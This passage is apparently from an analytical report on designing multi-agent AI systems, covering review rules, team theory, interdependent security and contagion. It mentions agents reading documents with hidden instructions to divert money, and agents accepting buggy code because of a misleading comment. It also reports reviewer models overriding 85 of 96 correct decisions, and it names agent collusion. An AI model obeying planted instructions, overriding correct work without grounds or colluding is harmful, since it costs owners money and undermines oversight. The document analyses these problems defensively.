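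The theorem assumes that each agent listens to others that are, on average, no more likely to be right than it is, and that agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them. A real agent might see that one colleague's calculation is valid and another's is not. Debate could therefore still raise the agents' average accuracy, but only if something makes right answers more persuasive than wrong ones. In the experiments, which used small models, average accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round, so right answers were not much more persuasive than wrong ones.

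Choi and colleagues tested a version of debate in which an agent that gave the right answer kept it for all later rounds, while agents with wrong answers could still change theirs. In five-round debates, this raised Qwen's average over seven sets of questions from about 71% to 83%, compared with 77% for a vote without debate. The method requires knowing the right answers in advance, so nobody could use it in practice. When agents were instead allowed to favor the majority's answer, debate improved to between 75% and 76%, which is still no better than the vote.

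### What makes a link corrective

An agent doesn't need to know the right answer in advance if it can test whether an answer is right. When such a test exists, as in programming, agents can keep the work that passes and revise the rest, much as the agents that translated Bun did with its compiler and test suite. Without one, the receiving agent needs something else the sender lacked, such as a second version of the answer or the page on which a figure appears. An agent that has read only the same material as the sender, and receives only the sender's conclusion, has little basis for deciding whether to accept that conclusion.

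The benefit depends mainly on how many of the sender's actual mistakes the check can detect. Take the acquisition report's chain of three agents, each right 90% of the time, and put a checkpoint after each one. The checkpoint wrongly rejects 5% of right answers, and after any rejection the agent makes a fresh attempt. If the checkpoint also rejects 80% of wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are right is

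(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.977.

The whole chain is then right 93.3% of the time instead of 72.9%, and the agents do only about 14% more work, not counting the checks. If the checkpoint misses mostly the same errors the agents miss and rejects only 30% of wrong answers, the chain is right 79.0% of the time.

The check also has to examine the work itself, not what an agent writes about it. In all six teams that Huang and colleagues tested, a code comment saying that someone had fixed a bug could lead the other agents to accept the code with the bug still in it. In the acquisition report, the checkpoint should therefore ignore a note that the accounts agent "has verified the debt" unless it can find the amounts in the filings.

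Finally, a checkpoint has to be able to block the claims it objects to. When Xie and colleagues let their checkpoint examine claims but not hold messages back, only 3.1% of runs stayed free of the planted error, hardly more than with no defense. Even when a message is blocked, the sender may be unable to correct it. An agent that misread a badly drafted contract may misread it again on every new attempt, which the calculation for the chain ignores. Xie and colleagues limit the number of attempts, after which their checkpoint removes any claim that still contradicts the record and passes on unconfirmed claims with a warning. If the removed or flagged claim is the company's debt, the valuation agent can't set a reliable price until someone has read the contract.

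## How should agents with one shared goal be arranged?

Any checkpoint will sometimes refuse a correct claim, and a developer who adds a second reviewer has to decide what happens when the two disagree. If both must approve, fewer bad proposals get through but more good ones fail. If one approval is enough, the reverse happens. Economists and computer scientists have studied such choices for the case in which one designer controls every agent and all of them pursue the same goal. (Agents with conflicting incentives need different models.)

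### One approval or two

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) compares two ways for an organization to choose projects. In a *hierarchy*, two reviewers must both approve a project. In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough, even if the other reviewer rejects the project. Sah and Stiglitz had bureaucracies and markets in mind, but the comparison applies equally to two agents that authorize a third agent's actions.

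Let *p* be the chance that one reviewer approves a proposal, and suppose that the reviewers are equally accurate and judge independently. A hierarchy accepts the proposal with probability *p*². In a polyarchy, the first reviewer approves with probability *p*, and if it doesn't, the second approves with probability *p*, which gives

*p* + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p* − *p*².

The difference between the two rules is 2*p*(1 − *p*), the chance that the reviewers disagree. Choosing a rule therefore means deciding what to do with proposals that get a split review. The polyarchy accepts them all, so it is better if they are worth accepting on average:

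share of good proposals × gain × *p*(1 − *p*) for good ones > share of bad proposals × loss × *p*(1 − *p*) for bad ones.

Suppose each reviewer approves 90% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones. Then *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09 for good proposals and 0.16 for bad ones. If half the proposals are good, the polyarchy does better only when the gain from a good proposal is more than about 1.78 times (0.16/0.09) the loss from a bad one.

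| Rule | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted | Reviews per good proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 81% | 4% | 1.9 |
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% | 1.0 |
| Either may approve | 99% | 36% | 1.1 |

Suppose an agent pays a firm's invoices and 99% of them are genuine. Holding up a genuine invoice costs 20 in late fees and staff time, and paying a false one loses the full amount. With the same two reviewers, requiring one approval is better for invoices up to about 1,100, and requiring two is better above that. A single reviewer's results are always halfway between those of the other two rules, so using one reviewer is best only if the second review costs more than it saves.

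### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Sah and Stiglitz assumed independent judgments. To relax this, let *r* be the correlation between the two reviewers' votes on proposals of the same kind, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that they always agree. From the definition that Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use, the chance that both approve is

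*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*),

and the chance of a split review falls to 2(1 − *r*)*p*(1 − *p*). Each side of the comparison is therefore multiplied by its own 1 − *r*. If *r* is the same for good and bad proposals, the factors cancel and the better rule stays the same.

Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models to measure how the votes correlate. The models judged factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Li and Hai assume that a score lies behind each vote. Among openly available models from different families, these scores had an average correlation of about 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones. For reviewers that approve 90% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones, those figures correspond to vote correlations of about 0.31 and 0.37.

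With these values, correlation hardly affects the choice of rule, moving the dividing line for invoices only from about 1,100 to about 1,200. But it removes much of the protection that the stricter rule seemed to offer, because two reviewers that must both approve now let through 9.9% of false invoices instead of 4%. Repeated samples from one model were even more correlated, with a median of 1.00, and taking a majority of three barely reduced the expected loss.

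The choice of rule changes more when reviewers agree much more often on one kind of proposal. Suppose half the proposals are good, and *r* is 0.2 for good proposals and 0.6 for bad ones. One approval is then the better rule once the gain exceeds 0.89 times the loss. Reviewers are more likely to approve the same bad proposal, so requiring a second approval stops few additional bad ones but still rejects many good ones. If the two correlations were swapped, the gain would have to exceed 3.6 times the loss.

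In some cases, unanimous approval is weaker evidence that a proposal is good than approval by a large majority. Suppose each of five reviewers approves 80% of good proposals, independently. Of the bad proposals, 15% contain something that all five misread, so all five approve. Each reviewer approves 10% of the other bad ones, again independently. Five approvals are only about twice as likely for a good proposal as for a bad one, but exactly four approvals are about 1,000 times as likely. Li and Hai show that this can happen in their model whenever errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones.

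They also tested how much a designer gains by taking all this into account. They estimated each model's approval rates and correlations from half of the cases, used the estimates to choose how many approvals to require, and measured the losses on the other half. Requiring a simple majority produced a loss of 60.25. A rule that considered how serious each kind of mistake was but treated the models as independent reduced the loss to 52.50, and including the correlations reduced it to 50.77. More than four fifths of the improvement came from weighing the seriousness of mistakes, which a developer can do without measuring correlations. Both halves came from the same four sets of questions, so the gain could be smaller on other work.

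### How strict each reviewer should be

So far, each reviewer has approved at the same rate under both rules, but Sah and Stiglitz point out that sensible reviewers would adjust how strict they are. In a hierarchy, each reviewer can be more lenient because it knows that the other also checks the proposal. In a polyarchy, a reviewer should be stricter because nobody rechecks an approval and the other reviewer has already rejected some of the proposals that arrive.

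With fixed approval rates, a larger share of bad proposals favors the hierarchy, but this can reverse when reviewers' approval thresholds can be chosen. Suppose a good proposal gains 1, a bad one loses 1, and only 30% are good. Each reviewer estimates a proposal's value with an error of up to 2 in either direction, all errors being equally likely. A reviewer that approves only estimates above 1 will accept half of the good proposals and none of the bad ones. Two such reviewers in a polyarchy, where either can approve, accept 75% of the good proposals, for an average profit of 0.225 per proposal. In a hierarchy, where both must approve, they accept only 25%. A hierarchy does best when one reviewer is lenient enough to pass every good proposal and the other stays strict enough to stop all the bad ones. Its profit is then 0.15 per proposal, the same as with the strict reviewer alone.

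The example assumes a standard that excludes every bad proposal, which few real reviewers can offer. But it shows that a developer should choose the approval rule and the reviewers' instructions together. An agent told to reject anything doubtful may be a good reviewer when one approval is enough but a poor one when two are required.

### When a reviewer can replace a decision

Many AI reviewers can replace another agent's answer with their own, so they can fix a mistake or spoil a correct answer. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) tested two rules for when the reviewer's choice becomes final, using two small models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Each task was to choose the best of seven policies, after ruling out any that broke a binding condition. Under *broad override*, the reviewer's choice always became final. Under an *evidence gate*, it became final only if the reviewer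 documented that the original choice broke the condition and the replacement didn't, and ordinary code verified the documentation.

With broad override, each model replaced 85 of 96 correct decisions with worse ones. The gate prevented all of this damage by design, and when the original choice had broken the condition, reviewers still found the best policy as often as with broad override. However, the gate also blocked improvements to choices that met the condition but weren't the best available. This mattered little in the policy tasks, where the reviewers rarely found such improvements. In a second set of tasks, about choosing public projects, the gate lowered the share of best choices in those cases by 51 percentage points for Qwen and 87.5 for Mistral.

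The better rule therefore depends on which mistakes the first agent usually makes, as in Sah and Stiglitz's model. With Qwen, the gate did better on the public projects when more than 46% of the proposals that met the condition were already the best choice. With Mistral, the threshold was 68%.

Ali tried a simpler remedy, telling the reviewer that it could keep, replace or escalate each decision. Qwen kept all 48 correct decisions but also 19 of the 48 that broke the condition, while Mistral replaced all 48 correct decisions. Both are weak reviewers by 2026 standards, and a stronger one would probably do less damage, but the experiment is a good reason to test a reviewer on correct work before letting it change anything.

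### When is a message worth sending?

Reviewers judge the same proposal, but the members of most teams take different actions that have to fit together, and each knows something the others don't. The economist Jacob Marschak set out an early theory of such teams in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), and he and Roy Radner developed it in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). In their theory, the members of a team share one goal but have different information. Each member acts on its own information, following a rule that the designer chose beforehand. The designer chooses all the rules together to get the best average result.

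The value of a message is the team's average result under the best rules that use the message, minus the average result under the best rules that don't. The message is worth sending if this value is greater than what the team loses by sending it.

In the acquisition example, suppose the buyer's bank is equally likely to treat leases as debt or as an ordinary running cost, and only the accounts agent has read which treatment it uses. The accounts and valuation agents must each choose a treatment. The report is worth 100 if both choose the bank's treatment and nothing if their choices differ, because the price will then count the leases twice or not at all. If both choose the other treatment, the report is consistent but the bank has to convert the figures. A message from the accounts agent reduces the total value by 5.

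| | Conversion is hard | Conversion is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Report using the other treatment | 20 | 96 |
| Best average result without a message | 60 | 98 |
| Result with a message, before its cost | 100 | 100 |
| Value of the message | 40 | 2 |
| Net benefit after paying 5 | 35 | −3 |

Without a message, the two agents do best in both cases by following a fixed rule, such as always treating leases as debt. The accounts agent should follow it even when it knows the bank does the opposite. If it acted on that knowledge without telling the valuation agent, the two would clash half the time and the average result would be only 50. Sending the message is worthwhile when conversion is hard, because the fixed rule is then a poor substitute for knowing the facts. When conversion is easy, the fixed rule is almost as good as knowing the facts, and sending the message lowers the net result.

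A message is also less useful if the valuation agent could have guessed its content. Suppose conversion is hard but the bank treats leases as debt 95% of the time. The fixed rule now averages 96, so sending a message every time raises the result by 4, less than the 5 deducted for sending it. The accounts agent can instead write only when the bank does something unusual. The average deduction is then 0.25, and the result still reaches 100 because the valuation agent can infer from silence that the usual treatment applies. The arrangement fails if a message gets lost, because the valuation agent can't distinguish a lost message from silence.

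A misread message can be worse than no message. When conversion is easy and the valuation agent misreads one message in ten and acts on the mistake, the average result is 90 before subtracting the cost of sending messages, compared with 98 under the fixed rule. People who design information systems by hand overlook such effects. *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory* reports an experiment in which only 10% of the subjects recommended the best solution. Some collected and shared too little information, while others shared so much that the improvements didn't cover its cost. In some cases the extra information lowered profits even before its cost was subtracted, because the decisions depended on one another.

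Developers rarely know the payoffs as exactly as the table gives them, but they can estimate a message's value by running the team with and without it. The comparison is fair only if the team without the message follows the best fixed rule. If the developer deletes the message and leaves the valuation agent to guess, the result will be 50 instead of 60 or 98, and the message will look more valuable than it is.

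### Why the best plan is hard to compute

The best rules for two agents and one fact were easy to find. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, the best rules are also easy to describe in an important special case that Radner solved. If all the uncertain quantities follow normal distributions and the cost is quadratic, each agent's best rule is a linear function of what it knows. But John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

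Planning becomes much harder when the agents act repeatedly. Each agent's plan has to specify what it will do after every sequence of observations it might make. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each step and makes one of two possible observations between steps. If it makes three decisions, its plan has to cover seven sequences (one with no observations, two with one observation and four with two), so it has 2⁷, or 128, possible plans. Two agents have 128², or 16,384, combinations of plans. With four decisions each, they have about 1.1 billion combinations, and with five, about 4.6 × 10¹⁸.

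Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, studied agents that share a goal, see different parts of a changing situation and act for a limited number of steps. They proved that finding the best plan is NEXP-complete even for two agents, which puts it among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. This means no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. No such proof is known for NP-complete problems. A single agent that sees the whole situation can compute its best plan in polynomial time. If it sees only part of the situation, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is probably intractable too but is thought to be easier than the problem for two agents.

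The theorem is about finding the best plan in the worst case, so a particular team may still perform well, and its developer may still find a good plan. Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein showed in 2003 that guaranteeing a plan close to the best is equally hard in general, but many real tasks have structure that makes planning easier. If the agents' tasks are nearly decomposable, for example, the developer can plan most of each agent's work separately.

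It also doesn't settle the choice between one agent and a team. The problem is hard because each agent must act without knowing what the others have seen. If the agents could share every observation instantly and without using any resources, they could plan as a single agent would. But real messages take time and computation, and one agent that tried to read everything might run out of context. Language-model agents follow instructions that a developer has written and revised; they don't compute optimal plans. It therefore makes sense for developers to test several arrangements rather than expect a general method that always finds the best one.

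### Agents that learn together

A developer can let agents learn a plan by *reinforcement learning* instead of designing one for them. The agents try actions, receive rewards and come to favor the actions that led to higher rewards. The simplest way is to let each agent learn separately and treat the others as part of its environment. But the others are learning too, so that environment keeps changing, and an action that once worked well may fail only because a partner has changed its behavior.

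Ming Tan compared separate and cooperating learners in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1993), using simulated hunters that chased prey on a grid. Sharing experience or learned behavior made the hunters learn faster but required communication. Sharing what they currently saw helped if they could use the information efficiently. When hunters had to catch the prey together, cooperating learners eventually did much better than separate ones, though they sometimes learned more slowly at first.

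Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, examined what goes wrong when agents learn separately. In their *climbing game*, two agents choose actions at the same time and both receive the reward shown.

| | Second agent plays A | Second plays B | Second plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First plays B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
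| First plays C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The highest reward is 11, when both agents play A. At first, each agent tries actions at random and sees only its own action and the reward. For the first agent, A then averages −6.3, B averages −5.7 and C averages 1.7. C also looks best to the second agent, so both settle on C and receive 5. The first agent then discovers that the reward rises to 6 if it plays B while the second plays C. Once the first has switched, the second discovers that playing B too raises the reward to 7. They stop improving there because both lose 30 if either tries A alone, so each learns to avoid A even though they would receive the most if both chose it.

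Claus and Boutilier compared these separate learners with *joint-action learners*, which observe both agents' actions and learn a value for every pair. Such an agent can learn that the reward is 11 when both play A, but it still has to predict what its partner will do. If it expects its partner to play either A or B, it should play A only if it thinks the chance of A is above 73%. If its partner has been playing B for a long time, it has no reason to think so. Learning about joint actions therefore didn't guarantee the best outcome either. Making the agents optimistic while exploring helped, because they kept trying actions that would bring a high reward if the partner cooperated.

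A designer who controls both agents has more options, because the agents can train under different conditions from those they will work in. In *centralized training with decentralized execution*, the training software has access to every agent's observations and actions, and uses them to evaluate each agent's actions. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations alone. QMIX, a well-known method from 2018, learns a score for each agent's actions and combines the scores into an estimate for the whole team. A higher score for one agent can never lower the team's estimate, so each agent can pick its own highest-scoring action. This restriction prevents QMIX from representing the climbing game exactly, because in that game whether A is better than B for one agent depends on what the other does. Other centralized methods don't have this restriction.

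In 2020, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reported in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* that separate learners using PPO, a common training method, needed little tuning to match or beat the leading centralized methods. The result was surprising because many researchers had expected centralized training to do better. The challenge is a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II, in which each agent controls one unit and sees only what is near it. The learners were independent only in a limited sense, since they shared one neural network and received a reward for the team's success. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggested that PPO copes well with partners that keep changing, perhaps because it limits how much an agent's behavior can change in one update.

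The battles were also a weak test of coordination. *SMACv2* (Ellis et al., 2023) showed that agents could do fairly well in many of them by following a fixed schedule and ignoring most of what they saw. It introduced a new version with random starting positions and unit types, in which agents have to react to one another. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Complex Fully Cooperative Tasks* (Papadopoulos et al., 2025) tested a wider range of tasks, including warehouse work. Several methods with the best published results on StarCraft and a football game did worse there than simpler, standard ones. In these results, neither separate nor centralized training is better overall. Separate training is a reasonable first choice when an agent can improve without its partners changing at the same time, but a poor one when the tasks resemble the climbing game.

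Most teams of language-model agents don't learn together this way, but a developer who improves them one prompt at a time can get stuck as the two learners did. Suppose a new format for the debt record would reduce errors if both the accounts agent and the valuation agent used it. When the developer changes only the accounts agent, the valuation agent misreads the record and the report gets worse. Changing only the valuation agent fails too, so the developer keeps the old format. The developer has to change both agents before testing to find the improvement.

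## What happens when linked agents have different owners?

A developer can change two agents at once only if both belong to the same firm. When a buyer's agent exchanges documents with a bank's agent, each firm decides for itself how carefully to check its own agent and how much to rely on the other's. Each firm pays for its own precautions, but part of the benefit goes to the other firm. Both firms can therefore make sensible decisions and still end up worse off than if one owner had decided for both.

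### Paying to protect a partner

In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) asked whether firms have enough reason to guard against a risk that also depends on what others do. Their main example is an airline deciding whether to screen checked bags. Screening stops the airline's own passengers from loading a bomb, but it doesn't stop a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. They write that El Al was the only airline that screened transferred bags at the time.

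Agents that forward documents can create the same problem. Suppose the buyer's agent and the bank's agent both collect outside documents, some of which contain hidden instructions to send money to a fraudster. A firm that doesn't screen these documents has a 10% chance of losing 100 because its own agent obeys such instructions. It also has a 20% chance of forwarding a document that costs its partner 100. Screening costs 9 and removes both risks. Neither firm rechecks what the other forwards, and each can lose at most 100.

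If neither firm screens, each has an expected loss of

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 = 28.

The table gives one firm's expected cost in each case.

| | Partner screens | Partner doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| Firm screens | 9 | 9 + 20 = 29 |
| Firm doesn't screen | 10 | 28 |

If the partner screens, screening reduces the firm's expected loss by 10, so it is worthwhile at any cost below 10. If the partner doesn't screen, screening reduces the firm's expected loss from 28 to 20, so it is worthwhile only at a cost below 8. The saving is smaller because one time in five, a document from the partner would have caused the loss anyway. In general, the cost limit is *pL* if the partner screens and *pL*(1 − *q*) if it doesn't, where *p* is the chance of the firm's own failure, *q* is the chance of harm from an unprotected partner, and *L* is the loss.

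If screening costs 9, there are two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own decision. Either both firms screen and pay 9 each, or neither does and each expects to lose 28. A firm that expects its partner not to screen does best by not screening either, so the second outcome can persist even though both firms would prefer the first.

If screening costs between 10 and 28, only the bad outcome is an equilibrium. At a cost of 15, both firms would gain if both screened, but a firm whose partner screens can save 5 by stopping. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a partner's promise to screen won't solve it.

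### Subsidies, liability and entry standards

If screening costs 9, an industry association could reach the good outcome by paying one firm slightly more than 1 to screen. That firm's cost would fall below 8, so it would screen whatever its partner did. The partner would then screen without a subsidy, because screening is worthwhile at any cost below 10 when the other firm is protected. A payment of about 1 would reduce the firms' combined expected cost from 56 to 18. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) studies this kind of tipping in larger groups and shows that the smallest coalition that can tip the whole group is also the cheapest to persuade.

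A fine of slightly more than 1 for not screening would have the same effect, and if it worked, no firm would have to pay it.

| Measure | Screening costs 9 | Screening costs 15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both screen or neither does | Neither screens |
| Subsidy for one firm | Both screen if it exceeds 1 | Only that firm screens, if it exceeds 7 |
| Liability for harm to the partner | Both screen | Both screen |
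| Entry standard | Both screen | Both screen if access is worth more than 5 |

Liability works at both costs because a firm has to count its partner's losses as its own. An unprotected firm with a protected partner would then expect to pay 10 for its own losses and 20 for its partner's, so it would screen at any cost below 30. But someone has to prove where the harm came from. Kunreuther and Heal point to the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103, after which experts needed months to establish which bag had held the bomb and where that bag had started its journey. Two firms whose agents exchanged thousands of messages could have a similar dispute, unless each kept records the other could trust.

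With an entry standard, a group refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't take the required precautions. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' association could have required its members to screen bags and let them refuse transfers from airlines that didn't. A marketplace for agents could likewise admit only agents whose owners screen outside documents. If screening costs a firm 15 and it expects to lose only 10 by staying out, it would join only if access were worth more than the difference of 5. The marketplace also has to check that members do the screening.

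### When there are many partners

The incentive to screen also depends on whether one harmful item can do damage more than once. A bomb destroys only one plane, so as the number of airlines grows, each becomes less likely to receive a particular bag, whereas a computer virus can infect every machine on a network. Kunreuther and Heal derive a formula for each case. The table uses the same probabilities as before and shows the highest cost at which a firm would screen if no others did.

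| Number of firms | Each harmful item strikes one firm | Each harmful item can strike every firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 8.2 | 0.1 |

In the right-hand column, the limit for *n* firms is *pL*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls towards zero as *n* grows. A false claim is more like a virus than a bomb, because an agent can send it to twenty others and still have it. If no other firm takes precautions, a firm in a large network of agents has almost no reason to spend money on precautions of its own. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) bases a theorem about financial agents on this effect, in which firms that decide separately invest too little in security.

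Unlike the airlines, agents can check what their partners send. Suppose screening stopped harmful documents from every source, including the partner. It would then be worth 28 to a firm with an unprotected partner and 10 to a firm with a protected one, so a careless partner would make screening more valuable. Kunreuther and Heal describe the same reversal for vaccines, which people have more reason to take when others don't. If screening cost 15, one firm would screen and the other wouldn't. Their combined cost would be 25, compared with 30 if both screened.

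In practice, a check on incoming claims is less effective than this. The receiving firm often can't see its partner's sources, and if both firms use similar models, the check may miss the same errors the sender missed. The more of these errors it misses, the closer the firms are to the airlines' position.

### How much to rely on others, and on how many

Owners also decide how many other firms to deal with and how much to depend on them. Economists have studied how these choices affect the spread of failures among banks and companies. *Financial Networks and Contagion* (Elliott, Golub and Jackson, 2012) models organizations that own shares in one another. An organization whose value drops below a threshold immediately loses more value, as when an airline that can't pay for fuel has to ground its planes. This loss reduces the value of its shareholders, some of which may then fall below their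 own thresholds.

Elliott and colleagues distinguish *integration*, the share of each organization that others in the network own, from *diversification*, the number of owners splitting that share. They simulated 100 organizations, each half-owned by the others. In one set of simulations, an organization failed if its value fell below 93% of its starting level. They wiped out one organization's own asset and counted the failures that followed.

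When organizations had an average of three or fewer links, less than 20% of them failed, because the network was in separate pieces. Cascades were largest with an average of 5 to 15 links. With more links, fewer organizations failed because each depended so little on any other.

A simple calculation shows why the middle range is dangerous. Suppose a firm gets half of its business in equal shares from a group of partners, and fails if it loses more than 7% of its business. With five partners, it loses 10% if one fails, so it fails too. With ten, it loses only 5%, so it survives unless another partner also fails. The simulated networks needed more links than this because some organizations had fewer links than average, and because organizations also suffered indirect losses.

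Greater integration generally made cascades of failures larger. But very high integration made a first failure less likely, because an organization that depends mostly on others loses little when its own asset fails.

How much an agent benefits from having more partners depends on how it uses what they send. Suppose the valuation agent averages ten firms' estimates of the same debt. If one estimate is 50 too high, the average is only 5 too high. But if the price depends on a different fact from each firm, every extra partner makes an error more likely. With ten firms that are each right 95% of the time, all ten facts are right only about 60% of the time.

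Elliott and colleagues also found that owners may have a reason to make their own failures worse. An organization's partners may pay to rescue it if its failure would hurt them, and they will pay more if the failure would cost them more. The owner of an agent that many others use could gain in the same way by making the agent hard to replace, for instance by keeping its records in a format that no other agent can read.

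### Links that absorb small losses and spread large ones

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) studies banks that lend to one another. Each bank must pay its depositors and other outside creditors before it repays other banks. If it can't repay those banks in full, they share the shortfall.

The table compares three networks of ten hypothetical banks with large debts to one another. Each bank has 1 left over after paying its outside creditors, and then one bank suffers a sudden loss. In the ring, each bank owes money to only one other. In the full network, each owes the same amount to every other bank. In the third network, the banks form two groups of five, with full links inside each group and none between them.

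| Network | Banks that fail after a loss of 7.5 | Banks that fail after a loss of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 7 | 10 |
| Full network | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five | 5 | 5 |

After a loss of 7.5, the first bank covers 1 and is short by 6.5. In the full network, each of the nine other banks loses about 0.7 and survives. In the ring, the next bank takes the whole shortfall, covers 1 and passes on 5.5. This continues until the eighth bank, which can cover the rest.

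A loss of 12 is more than the 10 that all the banks together can cover. In the full network, each of the other nine would have to cover about 1.2, so they all fail. With two separate groups, the five banks outside the damaged group lose nothing. The remaining loss falls on the outside creditors of the failed banks. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that this reversal holds generally in their model. Dense links are best for losses below the banks' total spare money. Above that level, the full network is as fragile as the ring, and weakly linked groups do better.

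Banks don't necessarily choose the safer network on their own. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and colleagues show that, under natural assumptions about lending contracts, a bank considers how its decisions affect its direct lenders but ignores the effect on the rest of the network.

The result for small losses applies to agents only when they share something divisible, such as a backlog of requests or a debt. Nine lenders can divide a loss of 9 into losses of 1 each, but when a false claim is sent to nine agents, each receives the whole claim. More links help against false claims only if they also bring evidence that exposes the claim. Weakly linked groups are useful in both cases, because a claim that never leaves its group can't mislead agents outside it. Acemoglu and colleagues caution that the best network depends on what passes along the links. In their earlier work on production,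 where effects were proportional to one another, the ring was as stable as any other comparable network.

### Two networks that need each other

Banks can survive a partner's failure if the loss is small enough, but some agents can't work at all without a particular partner. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models this kind of dependence between two networks. Its example is power stations that need computers to control them and computers that need electricity.

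In a hypothetical example, different firms run a large network of ordering agents and an equally large network of payment agents. The links within each network are random and average four per agent. Each ordering agent is also paired with one payment agent, and the two depend on each other. An agent works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network.

Now let a random fraction of the ordering agents fail, so that a share *p* remains. Their partners stop too. This cuts some of the surviving payment agents off from the rest of their network, which stops more ordering agents, and so on. Let *P* be the share of agents still working at the end. On average, an agent has 4*P* links to agents that still work, and the chance that it has none is e⁻⁴ᴾ. One network alone therefore settles at the largest solution of

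*P* = *p*(1 − e⁻⁴ᴾ).

With two networks, both the agent and its partner need such a link, so the condition is

*P* = *p*(1 − e⁻⁴ᴾ)².

The table shows the results.

| Share that survives the first failures | Still working, one network alone | Still working, each of two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 84% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |

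A single network shrinks gradually and loses its main body only when fewer than 25% of its agents survive the first failures. The linked pair needs about 61% to survive, or 2.4554 divided by the average number of links. Just below that level, the share of agents still working in each network drops from about 31% to almost none. An owner who saw the number of working agents falling slowly would have little warning of the collapse.

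Buldyrev and colleagues also found that highly connected nodes, or hubs, make a single network more resistant to random failures but don't protect two networks that depend on each other. A hub in one network may depend on a node in the other that has only one link, and the hub fails when that node fails.

The abrupt collapse depends on strict rules about when an agent fails. An ordering agent that can switch to another payment agent, or complete orders later, doesn't fail with its partner. Most agents also remain useful when they lose contact with the largest group in their network. The model therefore fits agents that need a specific partner's service to operate, and their owners have good reason to arrange a substitute in advance. It is of little use for understanding false claims, because an agent that believes one usually keeps working and passes it on.

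### A best level of connection

Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, found that some connection between networks can be better than none. They modeled load as grains of sand that fall on random nodes. When a node has more sand than it can hold, it sheds one grain to each neighbor, which may then overflow too. They connected two such networks by giving each node a link to the other network with some probability.

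Raising this probability from 0.05% to 7.5% made a large cascade in one network (affecting more than half of its nodes) 70% less likely, because that network could send excess load to the second. With still more links, large cascades became more common again, because the second network sent back more of its own load and each new link increased the total load the system could hold.

Brummitt's model gives a more favorable result than Buldyrev's because its links give nodes an outlet for excess load, whereas a node in Buldyrev's model needs its linked partner and stops working without it.

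The level of connection that is best for one owner isn't the best for everyone. Linking two networks to reduce the largest cascades in each made the largest cascades across the whole system bigger. When the two networks were unequal, the best level of connection was different for each, so only one could have the level that suited it. An owner trying to avoid small cascades would do best to keep its network isolated, but would then suffer more large ones.

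Firms whose agents send overflow work to one another face much the same choice. If a travel company's busy agents pass customers to an airline's agents, and vice versa, a few links can prevent delays, but too many could let a rush at one company overwhelm both. The 7.5% figure comes from random networks with three links per node and shouldn't guide the design of a real system. The model also doesn't establish a best level for exchanging claims, because an agent that sends a false claim still has it, unlike a node that sheds sand.

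### What agents add

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among agents into three kinds. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict is the same failure among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, as when sellers' agents keep prices high. The paper stresses that making each agent faithful to its owner doesn't prevent conflict when the owners' interests differ. If agents decided whether to pay for screening in the two-firm example, each agent could make the best choice for its own firm, and both firms could still expect to lose 28.

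Hammond and colleagues also point out that agents can change the network themselves. The links are mostly fixed in the models of banks and power grids, but agents may start dealing with other AI systems instead of people because those systems are cheaper, respond faster or are easier to work with. A few agents could then become far more important than any owner intended. A developer's update could also connect or disconnect many agents at once.

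A small experiment tested how information changes as it passes from one system to another. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles, and GPT-3.5 rewrote the articles repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 tried to answer the questions from the new text. It was right about 96% of the time at first and less than 60% of the time by the eighth rewrite. The average loss was about 6% per rewrite, which a publisher that rewrote an article only once might not notice. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and newer models probably lose less. In a financial network, each bank that covers part of a loss leaves less of it for the next, but in this experiment the errors accumulated from one rewrite to the next.

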